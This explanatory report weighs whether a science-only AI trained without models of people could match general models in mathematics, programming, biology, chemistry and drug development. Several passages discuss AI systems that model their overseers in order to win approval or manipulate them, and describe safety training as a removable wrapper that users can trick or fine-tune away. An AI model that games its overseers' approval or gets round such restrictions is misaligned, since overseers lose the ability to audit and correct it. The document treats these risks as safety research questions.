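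Mathematicians who have looked at the manuscripts are divided. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most to be correct or repairable but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop. Kevin Buzzard, a formal proof expert at Imperial College London, looked at thirty in his own field and found seven relevant and only one formally verified, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Still, about 156 of the 372 results (42%) have Lean proofs, and these would stand even if all the others were wrong, provided their formal statements are sound.

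This is less clearly a success for *general* models. OpenAI calls the system an "internal frontier model" and is working to release it, which suggests a general-purpose product. But the announcement does not describe how the model was trained, and much of that training may have been mathematical. The announcement is therefore good evidence of what a leading laboratory can now do in mathematics, but much weaker evidence that knowledge of other subjects helped.

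OpenAI later made larger claims. On 26 October it announced a proof, in any number of dimensions, of the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little space is needed to turn a needle. It also announced a disproof of a widely held assumption about how fast algorithms can be, and released the AI's output for both results. A third claim concerns Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of modern physics. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, OpenAI kept that 1,147-page proof private while five physicists examined it.

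On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, claimed to have worked with Claude to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which bears on how prime numbers are distributed. CNA's *From solving to ‘digesting’* expected human mathematicians to need a long time to confirm the proof. By early December its Lean code had passed the computer's checks and others had greatly shortened it, according to Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?*. If the proof holds up, it would be a strong result for general models, since Anthropic also sells Claude for office work. But Alpöge is an accomplished number theorist, and his contribution is hard to separate from the model's.

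### What formal proof still contributes

Systems that prove theorems only in Lean no longer lead in finding proofs, but formal proof has become more useful for checking them. Human referees cannot keep up with hundreds of manuscripts, and long proofs were already a problem for them before AI. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* cites the ternary Goldbach conjecture, which holds that every odd number above 5 is the sum of three primes. Harald Helfgott claimed a proof in 2013, which eventually grew to more than 500 pages and passed a formal check only in November 2026.

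The slow part used to be translating ordinary mathematics into Lean. In May 2026 Meta claimed to have translated 26 textbooks automatically, but the translations were full of errors. In early September a group of Anthropic's agents formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, producing about 13 million lines of code, and experts accepted the work. Two months later Anthropic could do the same in 30 hours. Axiom Math, a specialist startup, formalised the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof takes up tens of thousands of pages, and reported 96 minor errors in 47 published papers. A company that specialises in mathematics can therefore still compete with the largest laboratories in formalisation.

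Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement means what mathematicians intended. If someone formalising Goldbach's problem accidentally counted 1 as a prime, Lean would accept a proof of a weaker claim. A less serious mismatch occurred with the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid motion, which OpenAI claimed in September to have solved. Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and his team found that the Lean proof did not match the accompanying paper, Hindustan Times reported. Hansen thinks the code contains a valid solution, but a different one from the paper's.

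Formal proof also affects the safety argument for restricted AI. Kumar and Garrabrant worried that a system that models its overseers would learn to win their approval. Lean accepts or rejects a proof by fixed rules, so a system cannot get a proof accepted by pleasing an overseer. Once a person has checked the formal statement, mathematicians can therefore get much of the independent audit that Kumar and Garrabrant wanted, even from a general model. Engineers who judge a design for a transit system have no such checker. Restricting the system therefore adds the least safety in mathematics, which is also where a restricted system would be most useful.

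### A closer comparison in programming

The olympiad results come from different companies, years and methods, so they don't isolate the effect of specialising. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) comes closer, because it compares three of the company's own systems. The first, o1, was a general model trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI made the second, o1-ioi, by training o1 further on hard programming problems and adding a hand-designed procedure for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students. The third, o3, was a later general model with no contest-specific procedure.

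To run o1-ioi, OpenAI's researchers divided each problem into its subtasks and had the model write 10,000 programs for each subtask. They ran the programs on 256 test inputs that the model had also written, and grouped the programs that gave identical outputs. A scoring formula ranked the groups, with penalties for failed tests, and the system submitted up to 50 programs per problem, starting with the hardest subtasks.

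| System | Rating on Codeforces, a contest website | IOI 2024 points out of 600 |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 1,673 | not reported |
| o1-ioi, extra training only | 1,807 | not reported |
| o1-ioi, full procedure | 2,214 | 213 |
| o3, early versions | 2,724 | 395.64 |

Specialising o1 to produce o1-ioi raised its rating by 541 points, three-quarters of them from the hand-designed method for selecting programs. Fifty randomly chosen programs would have scored only 156 at the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), where the gold threshold was about 360. But o3, a general model, was rated another 510 points above o1-ioi. On the usual rating formula, a player with that lead is expected to win about 95% of the time.

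OpenAI's researchers also found that when it was hard to tell whether a fast program was right, o3 often wrote a slow, simple one and compared their outputs. Nobody had designed this check for o3, and it replaced part of what the researchers had built by hand for o1-ioi.

The comparison still isn't a controlled experiment, because OpenAI trained o3 with much more computing power than o1, and the version that attempted the IOI problems had newer training data. The researchers also didn't test whether o3's knowledge of history or cookery made it better at programming. They did show that the advantage of tuning an older model could disappear when the next general model arrived.

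Tuning remains worthwhile for anyone who needs the best result now. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) describes similar work on Nvidia's Nemotron models. One version scored 304 points on olympiad programming problems without reinforcement learning on code, and 502 after five rounds of a procedure that refines its solutions. The team then applied what it had learned to a separate system built just for IOI 2026. A developer can repeat such tuning on every new general model to stay slightly ahead of the untuned version. The developer of a STEM AI could not use this approach, because the general model it started from would already contain a model of people.

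### Where specialists hold

Mathematics suits language models unusually well because mathematicians write down nearly everything that matters to a proof. Specialist architectures are strongest in protein structure, genomics and weather forecasting, which depend on large collections of measurements that hardly anyone has described in words.

AlphaFold learns partly from protein structures determined in the laboratory and partly from the slight differences between versions of the same protein in related species. If a small amino acid at one position tends to be replaced by a large one in the same species where a large one at another position is replaced by a small one, the two positions probably touch, because the second change makes room for the first. By comparing thousands of related sequences, AlphaFold can infer which parts of a protein are close together. A general model may have been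 trained on every textbook account of this principle without having learned the patterns in the sequences.

A specialist system does not need a very specialised architecture. In genomics, the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, released Evo 2 in 2025. The model learned to predict the next letter of DNA much as a language model predicts the next word. It trained on roughly 9 trillion letters of DNA instead of human writing, so it is a specialist because of its data more than its method. Evo 2 is a better precedent for STEM AI than AlphaFold in one respect, because a general method worked on restricted data, though predicting DNA is very different from planning research.

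Specialist systems also have an advantage in weather forecasting, because a forecast contains so many numbers that a language model would be a very expensive way to produce one, even if it could forecast perfectly. DeepMind's GraphCast, published in 2023, was trained on about four decades of reconstructed global weather. It describes the atmosphere at one moment with more than 200 million numbers and can produce a ten-day forecast in about a minute. A language model would have to write those numbers out one token at a time, using at least 200 million tokens for each moment. By comparison, Leech and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's model used between 1 and 20 million tokens for an average mathematical result.

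Chess engines have a similar advantage in speed. Stockfish, a free program, can examine millions of positions a second, far more than a language model can consider by writing out its reasoning. Ege Erdil estimated on an Epoch AI podcast that going from the level of an ordinary club player to that of a world champion took about a 100,000-fold increase in computing power and software efficiency. Chess programs can also generate as much data as they need by playing themselves, and every game ends with a clear result.

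These fields share plentiful non-text data, a fixed form of question and answer, and a reliable way to score predictions. Where one of these is missing, specialist systems' advantage shrinks. Chemistry is an intermediate case. Chemists can write molecules as short strings of letters, such as CCO for ethanol, but much of what they know about reactions is scattered through papers and patents. In 2025 FutureHouse, a non-profit laboratory, further trained a general model with 24 billion parameters on hundreds of thousands of chemistry problems. The resulting model, ether0, designed molecules better than the leading general models of the time. This supports tuning a general model, but not training a model on chemistry alone. General models have also improved a great deal since then.

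General models and specialist systems are harder to compare fairly in biology and chemistry than in mathematics. Answers published before a general model was trained may be in its training data, and getting new answers requires laboratory work, which can take months. The result also depends on whether the general model can use specialist tools. A general model that has to predict a protein's shape unaided will probably do worse than AlphaFold, but one that can run AlphaFold will do about as well and can also explain the result. Scores from tests that forbid such tools would be a poor guide to which product a laboratory should buy.

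Results in physics are mixed for a related reason. Some of physics is nearly mathematics, but the rest depends on experiments that reasoning cannot replace. Defector describes an OpenAI researcher who used 400 million tokens without producing a realistic quantum theory of gravity. One failure on such a famous problem proves little, but success in mathematics is clearly not the same as success in science generally.

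The specialists' lead in prediction doesn't much strengthen the case for STEM AI, because AlphaFold, Evo 2 and GraphCast are all far narrower than the system Hubinger imagined. That system's work would be more like research mathematics, where general models have advanced fastest.

### Transfer between fields

General models may have advanced partly through transfer, in which training on one subject improves performance on another. OpenAI's programming experiments include a modest example. Models trained to reason did better than an ordinary language model on contest problems and on 65 larger coding projects. On those projects, the earliest reasoning model's first-attempt success rate was about 10 percentage points higher than the ordinary model's.

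If practice in programming helps with mathematics, and mathematics helps with physics, a STEM AI would keep those benefits because it could train on all three. It would lose only what science gains from novels, news and conversation, and none of the results in mathematics or programming measure that loss. Rathi and Radford found that removing medicine from the training data left a small model's knowledge of biology intact, so at least some neighbouring subjects help each other less than one might expect.

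A general model's knowledge of people helps it interpret a researcher's vague request or explain a result to a colleague from another field, even where that knowledge does not improve the science.

### Sharing the cost of the base model

Even if there were no transfer, general models would keep their cost advantage, since office customers pay for most of their training.

Let F be the cost of training the general model, s the share of its revenue that comes from science, and T the cost of tuning it for scientific work. If science has to cover only its share, the company needs to recover

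sF + T

from scientific customers. If F is $4 billion, s is 5% and T is $20 million, the total is $220 million. A restricted system of equal quality would have to cost no more than that to train if it were to charge scientists the same. Suppose its narrower data made it four times cheaper than the general model, at $1 billion. Its developer would still need about four and a half times as much revenue from the same scientists.

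The advantage also grows over time. Revenue from office customers helps pay for the next general model, which may also be better at science. A developer restricted to science has only its revenue from science to reinvest, so it could start with an equally good system and still fall behind. In Hubinger's terms, the system would lose training competitiveness because it had too few customers.

Using a finished model costs far less than training one, even on thousands of problems. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that an average result in OpenAI's October release cost between $100 and $1,000. If the failed attempts cost about the same, trying all 4,000 problems cost between $400,000 and $4 million, which is little for a laboratory that already owns the model.

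The argument about shared costs is much weaker for small specialist architectures. A system like AlphaFold can cost far less to train than a leading language model, so its developer does not need revenue from office customers to cover the expense. It can also cost much less to run on its intended task. Shared costs are therefore a bigger problem for a broad STEM AI than for a protein predictor, because the broad system would need training on a similar scale to a general model. A general model offered only for science also avoids the problem, as long as its owner sells the unrestricted version to everyone else.

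### Specialists as tools

General models can also use specialist systems instead of replacing them. OpenAI trained o1 to run code while solving problems, and a model can call a weather model, a chess engine or Lean in much the same way. The general model writes the input in the format the tool requires, then uses the output to choose its next step.

A biologist might ask a general model to alter an enzyme so that it keeps working at 70 °C. The model would read papers on heat-resistant enzymes, propose 200 altered sequences and run each through a structure predictor. It might discard 150 that seem likely to fold badly, use a second specialist program to estimate the stability of the rest, and recommend ten for the laboratory to make. The specialist programs would make the numerical predictions, while the general model would interpret the request, choose the programs and check whether their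 results conflicted.

With this arrangement, specialist systems can remain the best at their own tasks while customers deal mainly with a general model. The general model has to decide when to use AlphaFold and how far to trust its output, but it does not have to match AlphaFold at predicting protein structures. If it decides badly, it can spoil the work even when the specialist is excellent, for example by using AlphaFold on a kind of molecule for which its predictions are poor.

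A STEM AI could call the same tools. If it reasoned as well as a general model, access to AlphaFold would give neither an advantage, and scientists would choose between them on price and convenience. People can also coordinate the tools themselves, as many biologists already do when they run AlphaFold and interpret the results without an AI agent. This keeps the specialist system's narrowness as a safeguard, but adds the human delay that Branwen described.

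## Whether a strong science system can be trained without learning about people

To match general models in science, a STEM AI would have to learn to reason without most of the human writing those models learned from. Blocking a finished model's answers on other subjects does not reduce its scientific ability, but restricting its training data could reduce that ability greatly, depending on what the excluded writing contributes.

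### What science systems learn from people

Kumar and Garrabrant warned in *Thoughts on Human Models* that almost any task contains information about human purposes, and that turning a vague wish into an exact problem seems to require a model of the person who has it. Engineers who ask a system to design a better battery, for example, have to specify how much extra weight they would accept for a lower risk of fire, and the system can learn something about what people value from their answer. It learns little this way, since knowing the trade-off is still far from knowing how to deceive an engineer. In his conversation with Garrabrant, Shah suggested rating systems from 0 to 10 by how much they model humans, instead of asking whether they do so at all. A system that designs batteries might be near the bottom of that scale.

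A bigger difficulty is that people may be the best available teachers of reasoning. Kumar and Garrabrant concede that developers may want to copy parts of human thought because they work well, and that the copies could carry a lot of information about human preferences that is hard to separate out. Shah expected it to be far easier to learn general reasoning from humans than to rediscover it through something like evolution. Garrabrant was less sure that developers have much to learn from how people actually make decisions. He thought they might do as well by drawing on people's ideas of how an ideal reasoner should decide. Shah disagreed, though not confidently.

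A simple calculation supports Shah. Suppose a proof takes 30 steps, with 100 possible moves at each step. A system that chooses at random will find the proof about once in 10<sup>60</sup> attempts. If it has read enough mathematics to choose correctly half the time, it will succeed about once in a billion attempts, and if it chooses correctly four times in five, about once in 800. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen methods that sometimes succeed, so a system that has read nothing may never start to improve.

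### Self-play and experience

Systems have learned some games without human examples. DeepMind's AlphaGo learned Go partly from records of human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, was given only the rules and began with random moves, then improved by playing against itself. After three days, it won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. AlphaZero later learned chess and shogi the same way. Self-play avoids the problem of rare success because one player still has to win even when both are weak, and the opponent improves at the same rate as the learner.

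Science offers few problems like this. AlphaGo Zero played about 4.9 million games in those three days, and a laboratory running 100 experiments a day would need 134 years to run that many. A simulator would be faster, but the system might learn to exploit its errors. Donald Hobson, in the audience for Garrabrant and Shah's conversation, observed that self-play works on problems that a computer could solve by brute force given unlimited time. Garrabrant hoped that people could turn some scientific questions into problems of that kind, perhaps with a decent physics simulation, but he called this "super hard".

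Mathematics and programming are better candidates because a computer can check the answers. In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a language model set its own programming puzzles and solved them. Each puzzle has a program, an input and an output, and the model must work out one from the others. For example, if the program doubles a number and adds 3, and the output is 11, the model should answer that the input was 4. Ordinary software then runs the program to check the answer.

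The model earns a reward for each correct solution and another for setting puzzles of useful difficulty. The second reward is 1 minus the share of attempts that succeed, or zero if all of them succeed or all fail. A puzzle solved in two of eight attempts earns 0.75, and one solved in six earns 0.25. This keeps the puzzles slightly too hard for the model as it improves, much as an equally matched opponent keeps Go challenging for a player.

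Training on these puzzles also improved the model's mathematics. Two versions with 7 billion parameters gained an average of 10.9 and 15.2 percentage points in mathematics tests, although they had practised only on code. Other researchers' models, trained on programming problems chosen by experts, gained 0.65 points. Part of the larger gains may come from learning to format answers properly, because Zhao and colleagues penalised badly formatted ones. Even so, the result is some evidence that practice in one exact subject can help with another.

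But "zero data" describes only this second stage of training. The models had already learned from a large amount of human text.

| System | Starting point | What it learned from next |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero | Random parameters and the rules of a game | Games against itself |
| AlphaProof | A pretrained language model | Proof attempts checked by Lean |
| Absolute Zero | A pretrained language model | Programming puzzles it set itself |

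In Absolute Zero, larger starting models also gained more. The code-specialised versions gained an average of 5.7 points with 3 billion parameters, 10.2 with 7 billion and 13.2 with 14 billion. Larger models may simply learn faster, but the pattern also fits the idea that self-play mostly builds on abilities a model acquired from text. Training on self-set puzzles did not remove the other things the models had learned. One version, built on Meta's Llama, occasionally produced reasoning that Zhao and colleagues found concerning enough to call for research on safer training.

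Some researchers want to rely on human data much less. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, predict that AI agents will reach superhuman ability by learning mainly from experience. They argue that what AI can extract from human data in mathematics, coding and science "is rapidly approaching a limit" (quoted in Crouse, *Is 'The Era of Experience' Upon Us?*, 2025). Silver has since founded the company Ineffable Intelligence to build a superintelligence that discovers the foundations of all knowledge by itself.

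If such a company succeeded without any human text, its success would answer Shah's main objection to training a STEM AI. But the system might still learn about people. A laboratory agent that needs a manager's approval for each experiment has good reason to learn what the manager likes. Developers can keep people out of a system's experience by training it only in a simulator or a proof checker, but then it can learn only what those contain.

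### Filtering people out of the text

Developers could instead keep human writing and remove the parts that teach a model about people. Researchers have tested filtering mainly on hazardous or technical subjects. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tried to keep models from learning biology that could help someone make a weapon. They used a language model to extract technical terms from about 24,000 papers on the subject, then set aside any training document that contained at least two of those terms. Their stricter filter discarded all of these documents, between 8% and 9% of the total. A milder filter used a second program to keep the harmless ones in the final stage of training.

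The team trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. When the models had to judge possible answers one at a time, those trained on filtered data did no better than chance on questions about dangerous biology. They did about as well as a model trained on unfiltered data on tests of other subjects, everyday reasoning and reading comprehension. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

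O'Brien and colleagues then tried to undo the filtering by training the models on the missing subject. After 10,000 steps and about 305 million tokens, the filtered models still knew less than the unfiltered one. Safeguards that developers add after training usually fail within a few hundred steps.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) got a less reassuring result from filtering alone, though they measured something different. They removed the most medical fifth of a collection of educational web text, trained models on the rest, and measured how much medical text each model then needed to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. With about a billion parameters, the filtered model caught up after only 100,000 tokens, about the length of a novel. Part of what it had to learn was probably the vocabulary and style of medical papers, which are easier to learn than the facts that O'Brien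 and colleagues tested.

Glarou and Jaggi also tried suppressing medical knowledge. Once every 50 training steps, they adjusted the model to make it slightly worse at predicting some of the removed documents. The billion-parameter model needed 2.09 million tokens to catch up, about 20 times as many as after filtering alone. In the smallest model, with 113 million parameters, suppression only tripled the number. Suppression did little harm to the model's general knowledge, but it harmed its knowledge of biology slightly more than filtering alone did.

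| What the researchers removed | Largest model | Loss in neighbouring subjects | Effect of further training on the removed subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents on dangerous biology (O'Brien and colleagues) | 6.9 billion parameters | None apparent outside biology | Gap in knowledge remained after 305 million tokens |
| Medical words (Rathi and Radford) | 1.8 billion | Slight, in biology | Catching up took 13 times as many tokens as after a leading method of removing knowledge from a trained model |
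| Medical documents (Glarou and Jaggi) | 1.03 billion | Some, in biology | Model caught up on medical text after 0.10 million tokens |
| Medical documents, with suppression (Glarou and Jaggi) | 1.03 billion | Slightly more, in biology | Model caught up after 2.09 million tokens |

These experiments show that developers can remove a technical subject cheaply and, by some measures, durably. Removing knowledge of people would be much harder because that knowledge has no special vocabulary. A filter can search for the names of viruses, but a sentence such as "she waited until he had gone before opening the letter" teaches a model something about secrecy in ordinary words.

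Models seem to acquire some of this knowledge from ordinary text without anyone trying to teach it. Psychologists test for it with false-belief tasks. Suppose Anna puts her keys in a drawer and leaves, and Ben moves them to a shelf. Someone who understands that Anna does not know this will predict that she looks in the drawer. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (2026) tested an open model, OLMo 2, throughout its training and found that it began to beat chance on such tasks after training on 12.5% of its data. Larger models did better when a character's belief was false but mostly did worse when it was true, and their answers also depended on verbs such as "thinks". OLMo 2 had therefore learned patterns about minds but did not reliably understand them.

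Knowledge of minds may also be hard to separate from the ability to understand language. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) presents evidence that language models integrate reasoning about others' beliefs with inferring what a speaker means beyond the literal words. A science system needs to make such inferences to interpret a loosely written method or a colleague's request. If the two abilities rely on many of the same mechanisms, removing one will damage the other.

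O'Brien and colleagues hypothesize that filtering can remove precise knowledge that comes from a small part of the training data, such as how to modify a virus, but not general tendencies such as rudeness. Earlier attempts to make models less toxic by filtering had mixed results, and some filtered models were easier to trick than unfiltered ones. If the hypothesis is right, a developer could probably remove the findings of academic psychology but not a general sense of what people want and fear, because models learn that from nearly every kind of writing.

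A developer could go further and train only on scientific papers, but these also reveal how people think. Scientists use them to persuade reviewers, explain why a rival was mistaken and say which results surprised them. If a developer collected 100 billion tokens of scientific writing, 2% of which revealed something about how people think, and a filter removed 99% of that 2%, the system would still read 20 million such tokens. That is 200 times as many as Glarou and Jaggi's filtered model needed to catch up on medical text, although scattered remarks would teach less than concentrated training. Rathi and Radford cite an early example of this kind of leak, in which OpenAI's GPT-2 learned basic French from a collection of English documents because some of them contained short French quotations.

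A stricter filter would catch more text about people, but it would also remove more science. Rathi and Radford found that a poor filter could still work well if they set it to discard more text and used more computing power. The loss would be modest when filtering out medicine, but a filter that discarded every paper containing an argument between scientists would leave few good examples of how scientists reason.

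Filtering also fails when a user supplies the missing knowledge. In O'Brien and colleagues' experiments, filtered models did well on questions about dangerous biology after reading a passage containing the answer. A STEM AI with internet access could likewise read a book on negotiation and reason about it. Better reasoning would let it learn more this way, so its developers would also have to restrict what it could read after training.

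One result is more helpful to supporters of restricted AI. When Rathi and Radford trained models to decline medical questions, the models that had never seen medical words declined them about twice as often as an unfiltered model. A system that knows little about people might therefore still recognise questions about them. But these models were poor at telling one branch of medicine from another. A STEM AI with the same weakness might recognise that a question involved people, but not whether it concerned safe evacuation routes or ways to start a panic.

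### Formal and synthetic data

If developers cannot clean human text well enough, they could train on material that no person wrote. Computers can generate endless logical proofs, simulated worlds, and random programs with their outputs. Kumar and Garrabrant thought that an AI trained in a computer-generated virtual environment would be much less likely to develop models of humans than one trained on human text and video.

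It is unclear how much of what a system learned there would carry over to real science. Absolute Zero shows that practice with programs can improve a model's mathematics, and suggests that early training on code helps. A Qwen model specialised in code began 3.6 points behind the ordinary version in mathematics but ended 0.7 points ahead after both had trained on puzzles they set themselves. Both versions had already trained on human text, however, so the result does not show that a model could learn to reason from programs alone. A better test would train two models of the same size from random parameters, one on formal material and the other on human text, and compare them on scientific problems that neither had seen.

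However well it reasoned, a system trained on random programs would still need measurements to learn how enzymes behave. Evo 2 shows that a general method can learn from DNA without human prose. But a DNA sequence doesn't show which disease a gene affects or why a biologist might want to change it. Most of the writing that explains this is in the papers that developers were trying to avoid. People would have to translate each scientific question into a form the system could use and then translate the answer back.

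Developers might try to fill the gap with synthetic text, which another language model would generate to their specifications. This would give them more control over the subject matter, but that model would be a general one that had learned from people, and its assumptions about readers could pass into the text.

O'Brien and colleagues had trouble controlling what their models learned from synthetic text. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to rewrite papers on dangerous biology with false information, expecting that training their filtered models on the results would make them even more ignorant of the subject. Instead, the models' scores often rose. The team suspects that the false papers made the models familiar enough with biological concepts to guess answers, so they may not have learned any true facts. A developer who ordered millions of synthetic chemistry lessons could have the same trouble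 controlling what a model learned from them about people.

### A general model behind a fence

Because of these costs, most developers would find it easier to train a general model and block its use outside science. How well the block works depends partly on who controls the model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, describes safety training as often only a "wrapper" around abilities the model still has. Anyone who can train the model further can usually remove this wrapper quickly. A company that keeps the model on its own servers can prevent such training, though determined users may still trick the model into answering blocked questions.

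Even a topic restriction that nobody could get around would not restore the independent audit that Kumar and Garrabrant wanted. In their transit example, the question and the answer are both about engineering, so the restriction would allow a design chosen to win the engineers' approval.

With the fence, inspectors also couldn't use Garrabrant's simple rule against all thought about people, because a general model uses its knowledge of people even in ordinary scientific work. They would again have to tell helpful thoughts about people from manipulative ones.

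Fencing makes some misuse by customers harder, such as using a science product to write fraudulent messages or run a political campaign. But Kumar and Garrabrant were mainly worried about what the system itself might do. They advised developers to decide early whether to model humans, because a system that models humans should do it very well. Fencing is added after that decision has been made, so it can't affect it.

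O'Brien and colleagues suggest a compromise for hazardous knowledge. A company could train a model without it, keep the facts in a separate database, and give the model access only when it is working for trusted users. A developer could do the same with research on psychology or marketing. But this approach only restricts knowledge that the developer has kept out of the model, and filtering probably cannot keep out an everyday understanding of people.

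## What research requires besides reasoning

If developers built a system that reasoned superbly about science but knew almost nothing about people, how much research it could automate would depend on how much of research is reasoning.

### Sorting a researcher's tasks

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett tried to estimate this in the Epoch AI essay that compared research spending with the wage bill. They took 14 of medical scientists' tasks from O*NET, a US survey of occupations that rates how important each task is to a job. They counted a task as abstract reasoning if it needed only linguistic, logical or mathematical ability, which included coding and writing reports.

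Six of the 14 tasks qualified, including only one of the five most important, standardising drug doses and manufacturing methods. The other four, which did not qualify, were handling toxic materials safely, evaluating the effects of drugs and microorganisms, planning and directing studies of disease, and preparing and analysing tissue samples.

Erdil and Barnett then had GPT-4.5, an OpenAI language model, sort the tasks of 12 common research occupations by whether they needed only reasoning, complex use of a computer, or a person to be physically present. They concluded that much of research involves handling physical things and carrying out long projects.

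The method is crude, and they call their own labels guesses. They counted tasks rather than hours and gave each task a single label, so "plan and direct studies" doesn't count as reasoning at all, even though much of planning a study is reasoning. GPT-4.5 worked from short task descriptions. Medical scientists also do far more manual work than mathematicians. Weighting the 14 tasks by importance lowers the reasoning share only slightly, from 43% to 40%.

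Six of 14 tasks is too high a count for a system without human models. Three of the six are teaching doctors and technicians, conferring with health departments and industry, and advising physicians, all of which depend on understanding people. Two more are writing journal articles and grant applications. A restricted system could draft the technical parts of these, but both also have to persuade reviewers. That leaves one to three of the 14 tasks, depending on whether the writing tasks count.

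Erdil and Barnett conclude that AI will not "first automate science, then automate everything else". To take over research completely, a system would have to operate ordinary software, coordinate with human teams, manage long projects and run physical experiments. They argue that by the time AI can do all that, it will already have automated a large share of more routine jobs.

Progress since Erdil and Barnett wrote in 2025 supports part of their argument. AI has advanced fastest in mathematics, which is almost entirely reasoning, and general models were producing research-level proofs while people still did most office work. Agents have since taken over much of the computer work that Erdil and Barnett thought would hold research back. But AI has made much less progress on the physical tasks, so their claim about *full* automation still looks sound.

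Their claim about the order in which jobs will be automated is weaker. A laboratory can standardise its containers and rearrange its benches to suit robots, while a home care aide has to cope with every client's house as it is. Laboratory work could therefore be automated before some much lower-paid jobs. Whichever comes first, a system would need models of humans to coordinate with human teams. STEM AI leaves those models out, so it could automate only part of research.

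### One drug from target to approval

Reasoning can be a small part of drug development. Rentosertib is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and typically kills within two to four years of diagnosis. Insilico Medicine, a biotechnology company, used AI to choose the protein the drug acts on and to design the molecule.

*A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024) describes the early work. One program ranked possible target proteins using data from patients' tissue, maps of how proteins interact, and text from papers, grant applications and clinical trials. The top-ranked protein was TNIK, which nobody had studied as a target for this disease. A second program designed molecules to fit a pocket in TNIK, and chemists made and tested the most promising ones. The early leads bound well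 but dissolved poorly, and liver tests showed that the body would clear them quickly. Further rounds of design and testing produced rentosertib.

Even the choice of target drew on information about people. Insilico's researchers trained the program on data from before a certain date and checked whether it could predict which targets the drug industry pursued afterwards. The program was therefore partly learning what scientists and companies pay attention to, and a strict STEM AI might have to work without that information.

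Insilico found the target at the end of 2019 and hopes for approval in September 2030 (Proffitt, 2026, *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*). Its chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, said that AI speeds up the work until there is a candidate drug, but "after that, you're moving with the speed of traffic". The dates after July 2026 in this table are the company's plans.

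| Stage | Months | What takes most of the time |
|---|---|---|
| From target to candidate drug | 18 | Reasoning and laboratory work |
| From candidate to the launch of the final trial, July 2026 | 61 | Safety studies, then trials in volunteers and patients |
| Recruiting for the final trial, to November 2028 | 28 | Finding 320 patients at about 50 sites |
| Finishing treatment and analysing results, to December 2029 | 13 | A year of treatment for the last patients |
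| Preparing the application, to March 2030 | 3 | Writing and management |
| Review, to September 2030 | 6 | Regulators' assessment and their questions to the company |

The whole process takes 129 months. An AI that chose the target and designed the molecule instantly, without laboratory work, would cut that by 18 months, or 14%, to 111 months. The 18-month figure also comes from the company, and the review *Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical Development* advises caution about it. Insilico Medicine (2026) says early drug discovery usually takes two and a half to four years, so by its account AI has already saved between 12 and 30 months.

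Recruitment is slow because doctors must find people with the right form of a rare disease and persuade them to join. HCPLive (2026) reports that a Japanese trial in a related group of lung diseases enrolled patients at 41 sites over about 32 months, from October 2021 to June 2024. Managers can shorten this stage by choosing a good location for the trial. Zhavoronkov told GEN, a biotechnology news outlet, that Insilico ran an earlier trial in China because the country has many patients and enrols them quickly.

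A general AI might help here in ways a restricted one could not, for example by searching medical records for suitable patients, explaining the trial to them or answering regulators' questions. Recruitment, the application and the review take 37 months in Insilico's plan. Halving that time would save about as much as making discovery instant. But neither kind of AI can recruit more patients than are eligible and willing to take part, or shorten a year of treatment.

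### What the trials have found

The evidence that rentosertib works is still early. In a trial of 71 patients, split into four groups of only about 18 each, those on the highest once-daily dose could breathe out an average of 98.4 millilitres more after 12 weeks, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20.3 millilitres less. The lead investigator said in an Insilico Medicine announcement that larger studies would have to confirm the findings.

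Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill from the Japanese company Takeda, is closer to approval. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) should decide on it in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). In a direct comparison, 35% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 14% on a rival pill. HealthDay's *AAD* (2026) describes two other large trials in which about 70% of patients on zasocitinib had clear or almost clear skin, also after 16 weeks, compared with 11% to 13% on a placebo.

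Whether zasocitinib counts as an AI drug is disputed. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*, Nimbus discovered it by combining machine learning with physics-based simulations. Neither method requires knowledge about people, so the drug is a good precedent for restricted AI. But Takeda had to test it on nearly 3,000 patients in its final trials. As of October 2026, the FDA had not fully approved any drug discovered or designed by AI, and at least two earlier candidates had failed in trials.

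### Research without a laboratory

Experiments in AI research run on computers, so they need no patients or test tubes. If reasoning were enough for research in any field outside mathematics, it should be enough for AI research.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) tested this with two papers that other researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. One was about how far people can control the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when new data in a table differ from the data a model expects. An agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 was given each paper's research question and had six days to work on it, with $3,000 for using the model, additional computing power for experiments and internet access. One of each original paper's authors then graded the agent's paper like a conference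 submission.

Both graders rejected the agents' work, scoring it 2 and 1 out of 6. Yet the agents had done all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only to handle logistical problems, extend a deadline and ask for clearer writing. Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed 11 collaborators beforehand, and nine expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not fix.

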